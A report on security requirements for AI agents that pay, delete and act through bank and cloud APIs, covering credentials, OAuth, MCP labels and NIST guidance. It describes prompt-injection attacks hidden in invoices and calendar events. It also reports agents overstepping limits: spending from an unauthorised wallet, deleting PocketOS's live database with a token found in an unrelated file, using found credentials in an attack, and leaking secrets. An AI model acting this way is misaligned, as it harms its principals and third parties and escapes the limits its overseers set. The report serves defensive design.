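# Security requirements for AI agents that act through financial and service APIs

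## How an AI agent comes to act on a bank account or an outside service

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier for a person to decide what to do with, while an agent with the right tools can also send the letter, edit the supplier's record and pay the bill. The agent reaches other organisations through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that an organisation's computers accept from outside software, such as "create a payment" at a bank or "delete this server" at a cloud provider.

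Businesses connected software to banks this way long before language models existed. A conventional payment program follows steps that its programmers wrote in advance, while an agent works out the steps during the task, from an instruction in ordinary language and whatever else it reads. The bank receives the same kind of request in both cases and processes it the same way.

Tools that let agents act on outside services have multiplied. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and classified them by what they do. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads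 are a rough proxy for use because they don't show whether an agent ever ran the tool. A language model did the classifying, and human checkers agreed with its payment labels 83% of the time. The count also leaves out private tools that companies build for themselves. The study is decent evidence that any developer can now get a tool that lets an agent make payments, but it reveals little about how much money agents move.

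### One payment, from instruction to effect

Suppose a company's accounts-payable agent receives an invoice for $8,400 from a supplier the company has paid for years. A message sent with the invoice gives a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the message to divert the payment. This example is invented but plausible. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reports that the bank BNY was already using an agent for a related task, validating payment instructions, in June 2025.

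The chain begins with an instruction, such as a finance clerk typing "pay the invoices due this week". The clerk acts for the company, so the company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses "principal" more widely, for every party whose authority bears on the action. These parties are the human user, the firm that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents and the service being called. Each can have different permissions. For example, the clerk might have no right to approve anything over $5,000, while the agent's access to the bank has no such limit.

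The model receives the clerk's sentence along with a list of tools. Many agents get that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and the agent's software requests the list from it. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which is a template of the arguments the tool expects. The model picks a tool based on those descriptions and the task.

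The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function might be `create_payment`, and the arguments an amount of 8,400, a currency, an invoice number and the account to credit. The call is text, so no money moves until ordinary software around the model reads it and passes it on. Surapani and colleagues describe the model as only proposing an action, which leaves the surrounding system to establish whose authority the action relies on, decide whether it is allowed, and keep a record. An enforcement point can be placed between the proposal and its dispatch. Every tool call must pass through this component, which sits outside the model and can refuse the call.

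If the software forwards the call, it attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that the bank accepts as proof that the caller may use the service. The credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, such as "read balances" or "create payments from this account". If the bank's API finds that the credential is valid, its scope covers a payment and the request is well formed, the bank sends the $8,400. The call did not include the clerk's sentence or the message about the new account, so the bank cannot tell from the call alone whether this is the payment the company wanted.

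The result returns to the model as text, and the model continues from there. Under MCP, the agent's software should also give the model error messages from failed calls so that it can correct the call and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format. But if a payment went through and its confirmation was lost, trying again could pay the supplier twice. Shutting down the agent would not reverse the payment, because other people's systems already hold it as a credit in someone's account and an entry in a bank's books.

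The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises this traffic but guarantees little about its safety. Its draft authorization rules make authorization optional for implementers. Servers may attach labels describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. An MCP connection is also not inherently read-only. The brokerage Charles Schwab is developing connections through which agents could look up balances without moving money, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this restriction would come from the permissions the firm applies.

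### Three routes of access

The crudest way to give an agent access is to share a password. The agent logs in to the bank's website as the customer and can do whatever the customer can do there. The bank cannot tell the two apart, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), which reports that four large US financial firms moved in October 2026 to block such logins or make customers bear the risk. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects that sharing a login destroys accountability, since nobody can later establish whether the person or the agent made a given transfer. The post makes much the same complaint about agents that run on an employee's own computer under the employee's user account, because they inherit the employee's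 access even if nobody gives them a password.

A scoped token lets an agent act on an account without logging in as the customer. Typically, the customer logs in at the bank and approves a specific kind of access. The bank then issues the agent's software a token, a string of characters that grants only that access. OAuth 2.0 is the established standard for this. The bank can make the token expire quickly and can cancel it without changing the customer's password.

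Many API credentials fall short of that. An API key is usually a long-lived secret that gives access to anyone who presents it, and NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Even a good token grants permission only in broad terms. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as `email.send` carries no information about the task or the permitted recipient. Likewise, a "create payments" scope covers an $8,400 payment whether it goes to the supplier or to a thief.

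The remaining route is a payment credential that a card issuer or payment provider creates for one agent. It might be a card number that works at a single merchant, for up to $200, until Friday. The agent can use the credential only to pay and never gets access to the account behind it. The credential can be based on a mandate, a recorded and limited grant of authority from the principal that states what the agent may buy or pay and on what terms. The limits cap the loss from a bad decision but don't prevent one, so the agent could still spend $190 on the wrong printer. This route suits shopping better than it suits the invoice, where the money goes by bank transfer to an account number that somebody else supplied.

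### Four ways the payment goes wrong

The clerk's instruction, "Pay the invoices due this week", is ambiguous because it doesn't say what to do when a supplier's bank details have changed. The clerk may assume that any sensible colleague would call the supplier first. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but leaves the model to infer which operations the user meant to allow. A machine could check the result only if the permitted operations, recipients and time limits were written down. IBTimes UK notes that a customer might likewise let an assistant review their finances without expecting it to move money. In such a case, every component can work as designed and still produce an outcome the principal didn't want.

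A model error occurs when the model acts wrongly on an adequate instruction. It could read $8,400 as $84,000, match an invoice to the wrong supplier, or take a step that nobody permitted. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in internal training lacked the funds for a coding task and spent from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were test currency with no market value.

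Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The invoice might contain an instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white page, to update the supplier record and pay at once without asking anyone. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it has no dependable way to distinguish them. Every service that an agent reads from, such as an inbox, is therefore a possible source of instructions as well as a place to act. Stein adds that the harm requires both a tool that exposes the agent to hostile text and a tool that lets it act on that text. An accounts-payable agent has both because it must read invoices and pay them.

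Defences against prompt injection do not, on their own, protect a company against ordinary invoice fraud. A fraudulent message stating that "our bank details have changed" contains a false claim but no command, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing to remove. An agent could still believe the claim, much as a busy clerk might.

The "confused deputy" problem predates AI agents. A confused deputy is a program that has authority its user lacks and is led to use it on the user's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and the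 company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that hosted it, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. The code was correct when it was written and became dangerous when the compiler gained an extra permission. The accounts-payable agent is in the same position. Whoever sent the message about the new account has no right to spend the company's money, but the agent does, and it can end up sending that money wherever the sender chooses. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, in which untrusted content is acted on with the user's authority. The two ideas are still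 worth keeping separate, because injection is a way of getting hostile text obeyed, while the confused deputy is a flaw in how a system grants authority. Hardy's compiler had that flaw without any AI or hidden instructions.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but this soon became unwieldy as more kinds of authority came up. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. In the invoice example, the agent would have permission to pay only particular accounts that somebody had already verified, so an account number in an email would not by itself authorize a payment. The guidance for MCP tools contains a modest version of this idea. When a tool returns an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, the server should check on every later call that the caller has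 a right to use that basket, because a caller can know the identifier without having that right.

All four failures can produce the same tool call, with the right amount, a valid credential and the wrong account, and the bank would accept it. A security requirement to check only that the call is well formed and the credential is genuine would catch none of them.

### What makes a requirement usable

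A requirement for agents is useful when it states a rule precisely enough to test, names a component that enforces the rule, and calls for evidence that the component did so. Much current guidance meets only the first of these conditions, or none. For example, the MCP tools specification recommends a "human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", but it uses the word SHOULD, which in technical standards marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. It also says that servers MUST implement "proper access controls", which is compulsory, but it gives no test for "proper". An implementer could therefore comply with the specification and still let an agent pay a new account with nobody watching.

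For the invoice, a testable rule might be that the agent may not pay a supplier account whose details have changed until an employee has confirmed the change by calling the supplier on a phone number the company had before the change. The company could write this rule into the agent's instructions, but compliance would then depend on the same model that misreads amounts and follows instructions in stray text. A separate program that controls access to the bank can refuse the payment regardless of what the model outputs. The draft standard *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes a gateway that sends a tool call's arguments to a policy service before the tool runs. In the invoice case, those arguments would include the account number.

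The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own account. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They judge that few documented deployments manage all of this reliably, but they reviewed the literature and did not survey companies, so practice may be somewhat better or worse than they found. For the $8,400 payment, an auditor would need a record, made outside the model, of who confirmed the new account, which phone number they used, and whether they did it before the money left.

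## Which actions need stricter rules

It makes sense for an employee to phone the supplier before the company pays a changed account, but not each time the agent looks up a balance. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. A company therefore needs a way to identify high-consequence actions, which are those that are hard to reverse, move significant value, harm third parties if wrong, or widen the agent's own authority.

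### Five tests

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the service as on the action. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread at the cloud provider Railway, a customer asked for help after losing a database in mid-April 2026. An employee replied that Railway kept a storage volume for 48 hours after a customer deleted it from the web dashboard, but that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Whoever writes the rules has to find out how long the undo period lasts on the route the agent uses and check that the agent can't shorten it.

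Value is the easiest test to automate, because software can compare the amount in a call with a limit. But price is a poor guide to how strict the rules should be for actions other than payments. A storage volume that costs a few dollars a month might hold every booking a company has taken. Small payments can also add up, so there should be a limit on the total as well as on each call.

A company can choose to risk its own money on an agent, but its customers and suppliers usually had no say in that decision. Actions that could hurt them deserve stricter rules even when the company stands to lose little. Just reading data can cause harm. Anthropic had Claude score groups of tool calls for risk, from 1 for no consequences to 10 for substantial harm. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2. The scores are rough, and Anthropic recommends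 using them only to compare kinds of actions.

An agent can also legally commit a company without paying anything. It might accept a supplier's terms that tie the company to a three-year contract, and a payment limit would not stop this because no money moves when the agent accepts. *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, a risk description from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives the example of an agent that approves loans without the required credit or income checks.

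Changes to authority are easy to overlook because they often pass the other four tests. Adding a payee, raising a payment limit or creating a credential moves no money, and someone can reverse it in seconds. These changes are dangerous because of what they let the agent do next. If an agent may pay only verified accounts but can also add accounts to the verified list, the restriction doesn't limit whom it can pay. Changing a supplier's phone number can also be dangerous. A fraudster could get the agent to change the number one week and the bank account the next, and an employee who phoned to confirm the new account would reach the fraudster.

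### Why the tool's name does not settle the class

Suppose the accounts-payable agent calls `create_payment` twice. One call pays $84 to an electricity company whose account details have not changed in six years. The other pays $8,400 to a supplier whose details changed this morning. A rule that refers only to `create_payment` must either delay the electricity payment or let the supplier payment through.

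An enforcement point can read the amount and the account number from the call, but it has to look up the recent change in the company's own records. Such a fact is part of the policy state, the changing facts that a rule depends on.

FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* recommends that firms check the values in a command as well as its form. For example, `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf /` have the same form, but the first deletes one folder, typically of temporary files, while the second attempts to delete everything on the machine.

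### Four classes and their minimum controls

The table below combines the five tests, FINOS's guidance and lessons from a data loss at Railway. No standard prescribes these classes. Each class keeps the controls of the classes above it. If the tests put a call in different classes, the strictest one applies. It is safest to treat an unclassified call as hard to undo.

| Class | What belongs in it | Examples | Minimum controls |
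|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Calls that change nothing in the service | Look up a balance; list invoices | A credential that cannot make changes; access only to records the task needs; a log of what the agent read |
| Reversible | Changes the principal can undo cheaply before they affect anyone else | Draft a payment; label an invoice | Limits on which records the agent can change; an undo route that the agent cannot disable |
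| Hard to undo or costly | Calls that are irreversible, valuable, harmful to third parties or legally binding | Pay a supplier; delete live data; accept a contract | A check outside the model of the arguments and current facts; limits on amount and recipient; a person's approval for unusual cases |
| Authority-changing | Calls that increase what the agent, or someone using it, can do later | Add a payee; raise a limit; create a credential | No permission for such calls in the agent's everyday credential; a person makes the change through a separate login; a notice to the account owner |

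The last two rows cover high-consequence actions. Authority changes have their own row because approving individual payments offers little protection once an agent can change the payment rules.

The FINOS framework bases an agent's permissions on its role. For example, a customer service agent gets read-only access to accounts, and a trading agent can act only within set position limits. Firms then adjust these permissions for the value of the transaction, the sensitivity of the customer, the time of day and the location. An agent that needs temporary extra access must get a person's approval, and the access later expires. The framework also calls for separation of duties, so no single agent can complete a high-risk process from beginning to end. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each firm to decide what counts as high-risk.

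Roles and classes serve different purposes. A role removes calls that an agent should never make, such as payments by a customer service agent. It doesn't separate the routine payment from the diverted one, because an accounts-payable agent is supposed to pay suppliers. FINOS's value threshold might catch the $8,400 payment. FINOS doesn't list a recent change of account as a factor, but a firm could add it, since FINOS tells firms to build their own business rules into permissions. FINOS also suggests that several agents of different types take part in approvals, but this is weaker because two agents that read the same fraudulent message could both accept it as genuine.

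Any scheme that classifies calls one at a time can miss harmful combinations. FINOS warns that an agent can chain permitted calls to reach a result that its permissions were supposed to prevent. These chains often include read-only calls. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this type on an agent with a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. They put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. Looking up the calendar was harmless by itself, but it exposed the agent to those instructions.

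### Labels from the tool's own provider

MCP has labels, called tool annotations, that look as though they could do some of this sorting. A March 2026 blog post by its maintainers explains them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The read-only label means that a tool changes nothing. The destructive label marks tools that may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. The idempotent label means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, so a retry is safe. The open-world label marks tools that interact with outside parties, whose content might be hostile.

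If a developer supplies no labels, the agent's software should treat the tool as one that makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outsiders. Many developers leave the labels off, and the maintainers report that client software varies in how strictly it follows these cautious defaults. Clients most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool automatically and show a warning before a destructive one.

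The tool's provider writes the label, so a tool marked as read-only may still delete files. During the original design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint, and the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, keeps the labels optional. The maintainers report that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, which weakens the rule against relying on untrusted servers' labels. A user who installs a tool from the internet has in effect vouched for its labels. MCP also lets a server's list of tools change, so a review at installation can go out of date.

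An untrusted label is useful for adding caution, because asking the user before running a tool labeled destructive does little harm even if the label is wrong. Skipping the question because a tool is labeled read-only is safe only when the label is true.

Even accurate labels don't match the four classes well. Earlier developer documentation from Model Context Protocol defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates. Adding a payee and creating a credential are both additive updates, so a provider could truthfully label both tools non-destructive. A client that warns only about destructive tools would then let the agent expand its own authority without a warning. The labels also don't indicate an action's value or whether it creates a legal commitment. Each label applies to a whole tool, so `create_payment` has the same label for an $84 payment as for an $84,000 payment.

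A working group that includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether software should determine some labels during each call. For now, the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees, meaning ordinary software that gives the same result for the same input.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's study has the best 2026 figures on this question. Its researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers using Claude through the public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

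The 0.8% figure probably understates the share of irreversible calls for an agent that handles payments. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and coding agents often make long runs of small edits that are easy to reverse. Sampling by call gives those long runs extra weight. An agent that pays invoices all day would presumably have a far higher share.

Many of Claude's classifications may also be guesses. For example, a request to delete a storage volume can look the same whether the provider keeps the data for 48 hours or destroys it at once. The researchers could not tell whether financial trades in the data took place, and they believe many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. They also found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. The data come from one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026,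 and agents have changed since then.

Many changes to the outside world are reversible, so the low share of irreversible calls is consistent with the UK study's finding that most downloads are of tools that make such changes. Anthropic's figure suggests that a company could put strict controls on irreversible calls without slowing most of an agent's work. It doesn't measure the potential damage, because the harm from a single bad call can outweigh the value of thousands of good ones.

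### The deletion of PocketOS's data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The date is from the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's first-hand account.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system, it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do that, it searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one deletion request, which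 erased the live database and the backups in the same volume within nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion request, the token's broad permissions and the API's lack of an undo. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Railway recovered it from disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

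Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its behaviour. The confession also quotes a rule from the agent's instructions that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover this deletion, because the agent deleted the volume through a web request and not through git, a program for managing versions of code.

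The call to delete the volume belonged in the hard-to-undo class because the API offered no way to reverse it, and the rental businesses and their customers suffered much of the harm. It was not an authority-changing call, because the token already had permission to delete. The same function would have done little harm if called on a volume that held only disposable test data.

A token limited to web domains would have prevented the loss. So would an enforcement point that checked whether the volume was in live use, provided the agent couldn't bypass it. MCP's labels wouldn't have helped, because the agent sent its request from a command line rather than through a labelled Railway tool. FINOS warns that an agent that can run commands can bypass controls on its other tools, and recommends that firms also enforce limits in the agent's operating system.

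Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it would hold volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours, so a customer can now recover from the same mistake. Deleting a live database still shouldn't be classed as reversible, because the businesses that depend on it would be without it until someone noticed and restored the data.

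## Agent identity and limited credentials

The request that deleted PocketOS's database carried a valid token that the company's founder had created, so Railway's API treated it as a request from the company. A service can give an agent tighter limits than its principal only if it can tell the two apart. For example, a bank might let a finance clerk pay any supplier but let the clerk's agent pay only accounts that an employee has verified. To do this, the bank has to know which agent sent each request and whom the agent was acting for. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, treats both as baseline requirements for trusting agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

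### What a shared password destroys

If a customer shares a password with an agent and tells it to spend no more than $200, the bank can't enforce that limit on the agent without also applying it to the customer. According to National Law Review, password sharing also defeats multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The code is meant to show that the customer is present, but it no longer does so once the customer passes it to an agent.

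The bank's records become unreliable too. If the accounts-payable agent used the clerk's password to send $8,400 to a thief, the bank's log would list the clerk as the sender.

The customer also loses the ability to cut off only the agent. Changing the password affects every person and program that uses it, and may not stop the agent if the bank has registered the agent's device as trusted. National Law Review therefore suggests that banks prepare to replace login details and reset device registrations when a customer asks.

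An agent that holds a secret can also give it away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity management software, on agents built with the open-source platform OpenClaw. When Okta asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, it entered every credential it had, including passwords and API keys. Another agent gave the researchers a token, then warned them that somebody should revoke it. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem, and these anecdotes don't show how often agents leak secrets. But they support keeping secrets in the software around the model, which can attach a credential to an approved call without showing it to the model.

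### What the banks did in October 2026

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in autumn 2026, and banks worried that customers would give it their passwords. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents, including Muse, act inside customer accounts. Other firms announced restrictions over the following days. The table combines National Law Review's account with a Reuters report of 22 October by Nair, Basil and colleagues.

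| Firm | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents acting inside customer accounts | Read-only data, such as balances, through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agents | Read-only data; Schwab is developing controlled connections that won't let agents move money |
| Citigroup | Third-party agents that log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
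| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block; from 24 November it may end an agent's access at any time | Agents at the customer's own risk; read-only data |

National Law Review says that all four firms it covers block agents outright, but the details it gives show only three doing so, because Wells Fargo changed its terms instead. Gulf News, relaying an Axios report, also names Bank of America among the institutions dealing with the issue but does not say that it blocks agents.

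The blocking is well supported, since executives described it in public and two people familiar with the situation confirmed it to Reuters. The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is much weaker. That claim comes from Axios, which cited unnamed people in reporting that some agents had attempted actions their users apparently hadn't requested. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

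A bank cannot easily judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because it sees the transfer but not what the customer asked for. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes federal incident guidance of 16 October that counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so a transfer caused by prompt injection would not count. Investigators would need the agent provider's records to tell whether the operator, an attacker or neither directed a transfer.

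Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorized agents to move client money. He thinks the number is small because few clients use agents this way. It also includes only the agents that Schwab recognized, so it may miss an agent that uses a client's password and behaves much like the client.

Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's money from a checking account paying roughly 0.1% to an alternative paying 3.3% or more. National Law Review cites one estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security complaint is still valid, since a shared password removes the bank's controls. But a bank could address it by offering agents a payment route with limits. JPMorgan has given no timeline for direct agent access.

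Without such a route, some customers will probably keep sharing passwords. NIST argues that for consumer services generally, the secure path also has to be the easy one. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let its agents signal that they are acting for a customer. The signal would help a bank recognise agents that send it, but a malicious agent could leave it out.

### NIST's ten tenets

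Booth (2026) set out ten principles with two colleagues at NIST and one at the research organisation MITRE in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post published on 27 October. Adopting them is voluntary because a blog post creates no legal duties. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them as NIST's starting blueprint for agent identity systems in businesses and consumer services.

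NIST now uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is the same kind of software as the accounts-payable agent, and the name doesn't imply that it is smarter than people.

Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

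NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together. Biometric Update gives the example of a confused deputy attack. In the invoice case, a record of delegation would show whose authority the agent was using, and minimal access would exclude unverified accounts. Keeping the policy outside the model would stop the invoice's sender from changing the list of accounts. A deterministic check would refuse the payment every time, regardless of the invoice's wording.

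Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 similarly calls for a unique identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and the ability to halt an agent immediately, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The two governments broadly agree on the aims, but the means are less settled. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, still sought input on how a business might identify its agents. It drew about 650 responses. Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and plans to publish a practice guide with working examples.

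*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. Services would check the identity and those facts at every critical operation. These checks should detect an agent that somebody has altered, but they would not detect an unaltered agent that accepts a fraudulent invoice as genuine.

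NIST expects organisations to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, tools and environment. A company therefore has to turn "minimal" and "temporary" into testable rules, such as limiting a credential to payments to one account and having it expire after ten minutes.

### How a limited credential works

Suppose an employee has called the supplier's old phone number and confirmed that the new account is genuine. The agent now needs permission to make one payment of $8,400 to that account. Extensions to the OAuth 2.0 standard cover most of what the company needs. In this example, the bank runs the authorization server, which issues tokens that the bank's payment API accepts.

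**A credential should cover only one task.** An ordinary OAuth scope might let the agent create payments in general. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent's software request a narrower permission by listing the type of action, the amount, the currency and the receiving account. The clerk approves those details, and the server ties them to the token. Another extension, Resource Indicators, lets the software name the API it will call. The server can then restrict the token to that API, so that other services will reject it.

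The bank defines which details its server and API can process. OAuth has no standard field for "only after an employee has phoned the supplier" or "only if nobody has paid this invoice already". The company could enforce such conditions itself, or the bank could create its own fields for them, but other banks might not recognise those fields. A token for $8,400 could also be used for more than one payment unless the bank records that the agent has used it and refuses it the next time.

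Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) instead ties a token to a cryptographic key pair. The agent's software creates the pair and keeps one key private, and the server links the token to the public key. With each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the request's method, web address and time, and the API checks that the proof matches the token. If Crane's token had been bound this way, the agent that found it in an unrelated file couldn't have used it without also getting the private key.

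DPoP protects against stolen tokens but not against bad decisions. The software signs requests the same way whether the model is working properly or following instructions hidden in an invoice. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which in a payment call normally contains the amount and account number. The API has to compare those values with the details the clerk approved.

**A sub-agent should get a narrower credential.** The accounts-payable agent might ask a sub-agent to submit the payment. With OAuth Token Exchange, the main agent's software can present its own token and request a more limited one for the sub-agent. The new token can identify the company whose authority the sub-agent is using, the sub-agent itself, and any agents earlier in the chain.

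The standard lets the requester ask for less access, but it relies on the server's policy to ensure that the new token is narrower. Under the standard, services also base access decisions on the current agent and treat earlier agents as information only. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, when one agent calls a second agent, which then calls a service, the service often receives the second agent's credential but not the limits that the user originally set. If the helper's token permits payments in general, the bank cannot know that the clerk approved only one account.

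Developers of Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, are working on ways to carry this context along the whole chain, so that authority shrinks each time an agent delegates. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says that current frameworks handle simple agent scenarios, but that delegated authority among highly autonomous agents remains a long-term problem. Delegation is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company may run its own authorization server and name permissions differently.

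The server sets an expiry time, after which the API must reject the access token. Ten minutes might be plenty for one payment. NIST observes that developers often give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them. A short expiry time can be misleading if the server also issues a refresh token, which lets the software get new access tokens without asking the clerk again. An agent with a ten-minute access token and a three-month refresh token effectively has three months of access.

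An expiry time can't depend on an event, such as the end of the task or another change to the supplier's details. If an employee discovers two minutes after approval that the new account is fraudulent, a ten-minute token remains valid for another eight minutes. Using it then would be stale authorization, meaning permission that was correct when given but is acted on after the facts have changed.

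**An agent's token should be revoked when something goes wrong.** The agent's software can cancel a token with a standard OAuth request, and a bank can offer customers a button that does the same. But many APIs check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Token Introspection, an OAuth extension, lets an API check with the server whether a token is still active. This adds a lookup to each call, which seems reasonable for payments and other high-consequence actions.

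Cancelling the main agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the helper's, because Token Exchange doesn't automatically link the two. Linking them requires a separate system that tracks which tokens came from which. Credentials can also remain after an agent is retired. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a framework from the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, that lists orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks of retiring an agent.

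A company could turn this into a testable requirement. For example, within 60 seconds of an employee cancelling an agent's access, the payment API must refuse every token issued to that agent or derived from its tokens. An auditor could check this by cancelling a test agent and then trying its tokens and its helpers' tokens. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, they emphasise token verification, control over a token's whole life and continuous monitoring.

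### Credentials and accounts that the agent acquires

All these controls apply to credentials that someone deliberately gives an agent, but an agent may pick up others as it works. It might find a credential, as the PocketOS agent did. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used them in an attack on it. An agent might also obtain new access through a permitted call. For example, the accounts-payable agent might register with a supplier's billing portal to download an invoice and receive an API key that can also change the supplier's payment details.

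*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that permission to acquire something should not automatically include permission to use it. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and delivery all pass their checks, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A system that checked only the purchase would not detect either problem.

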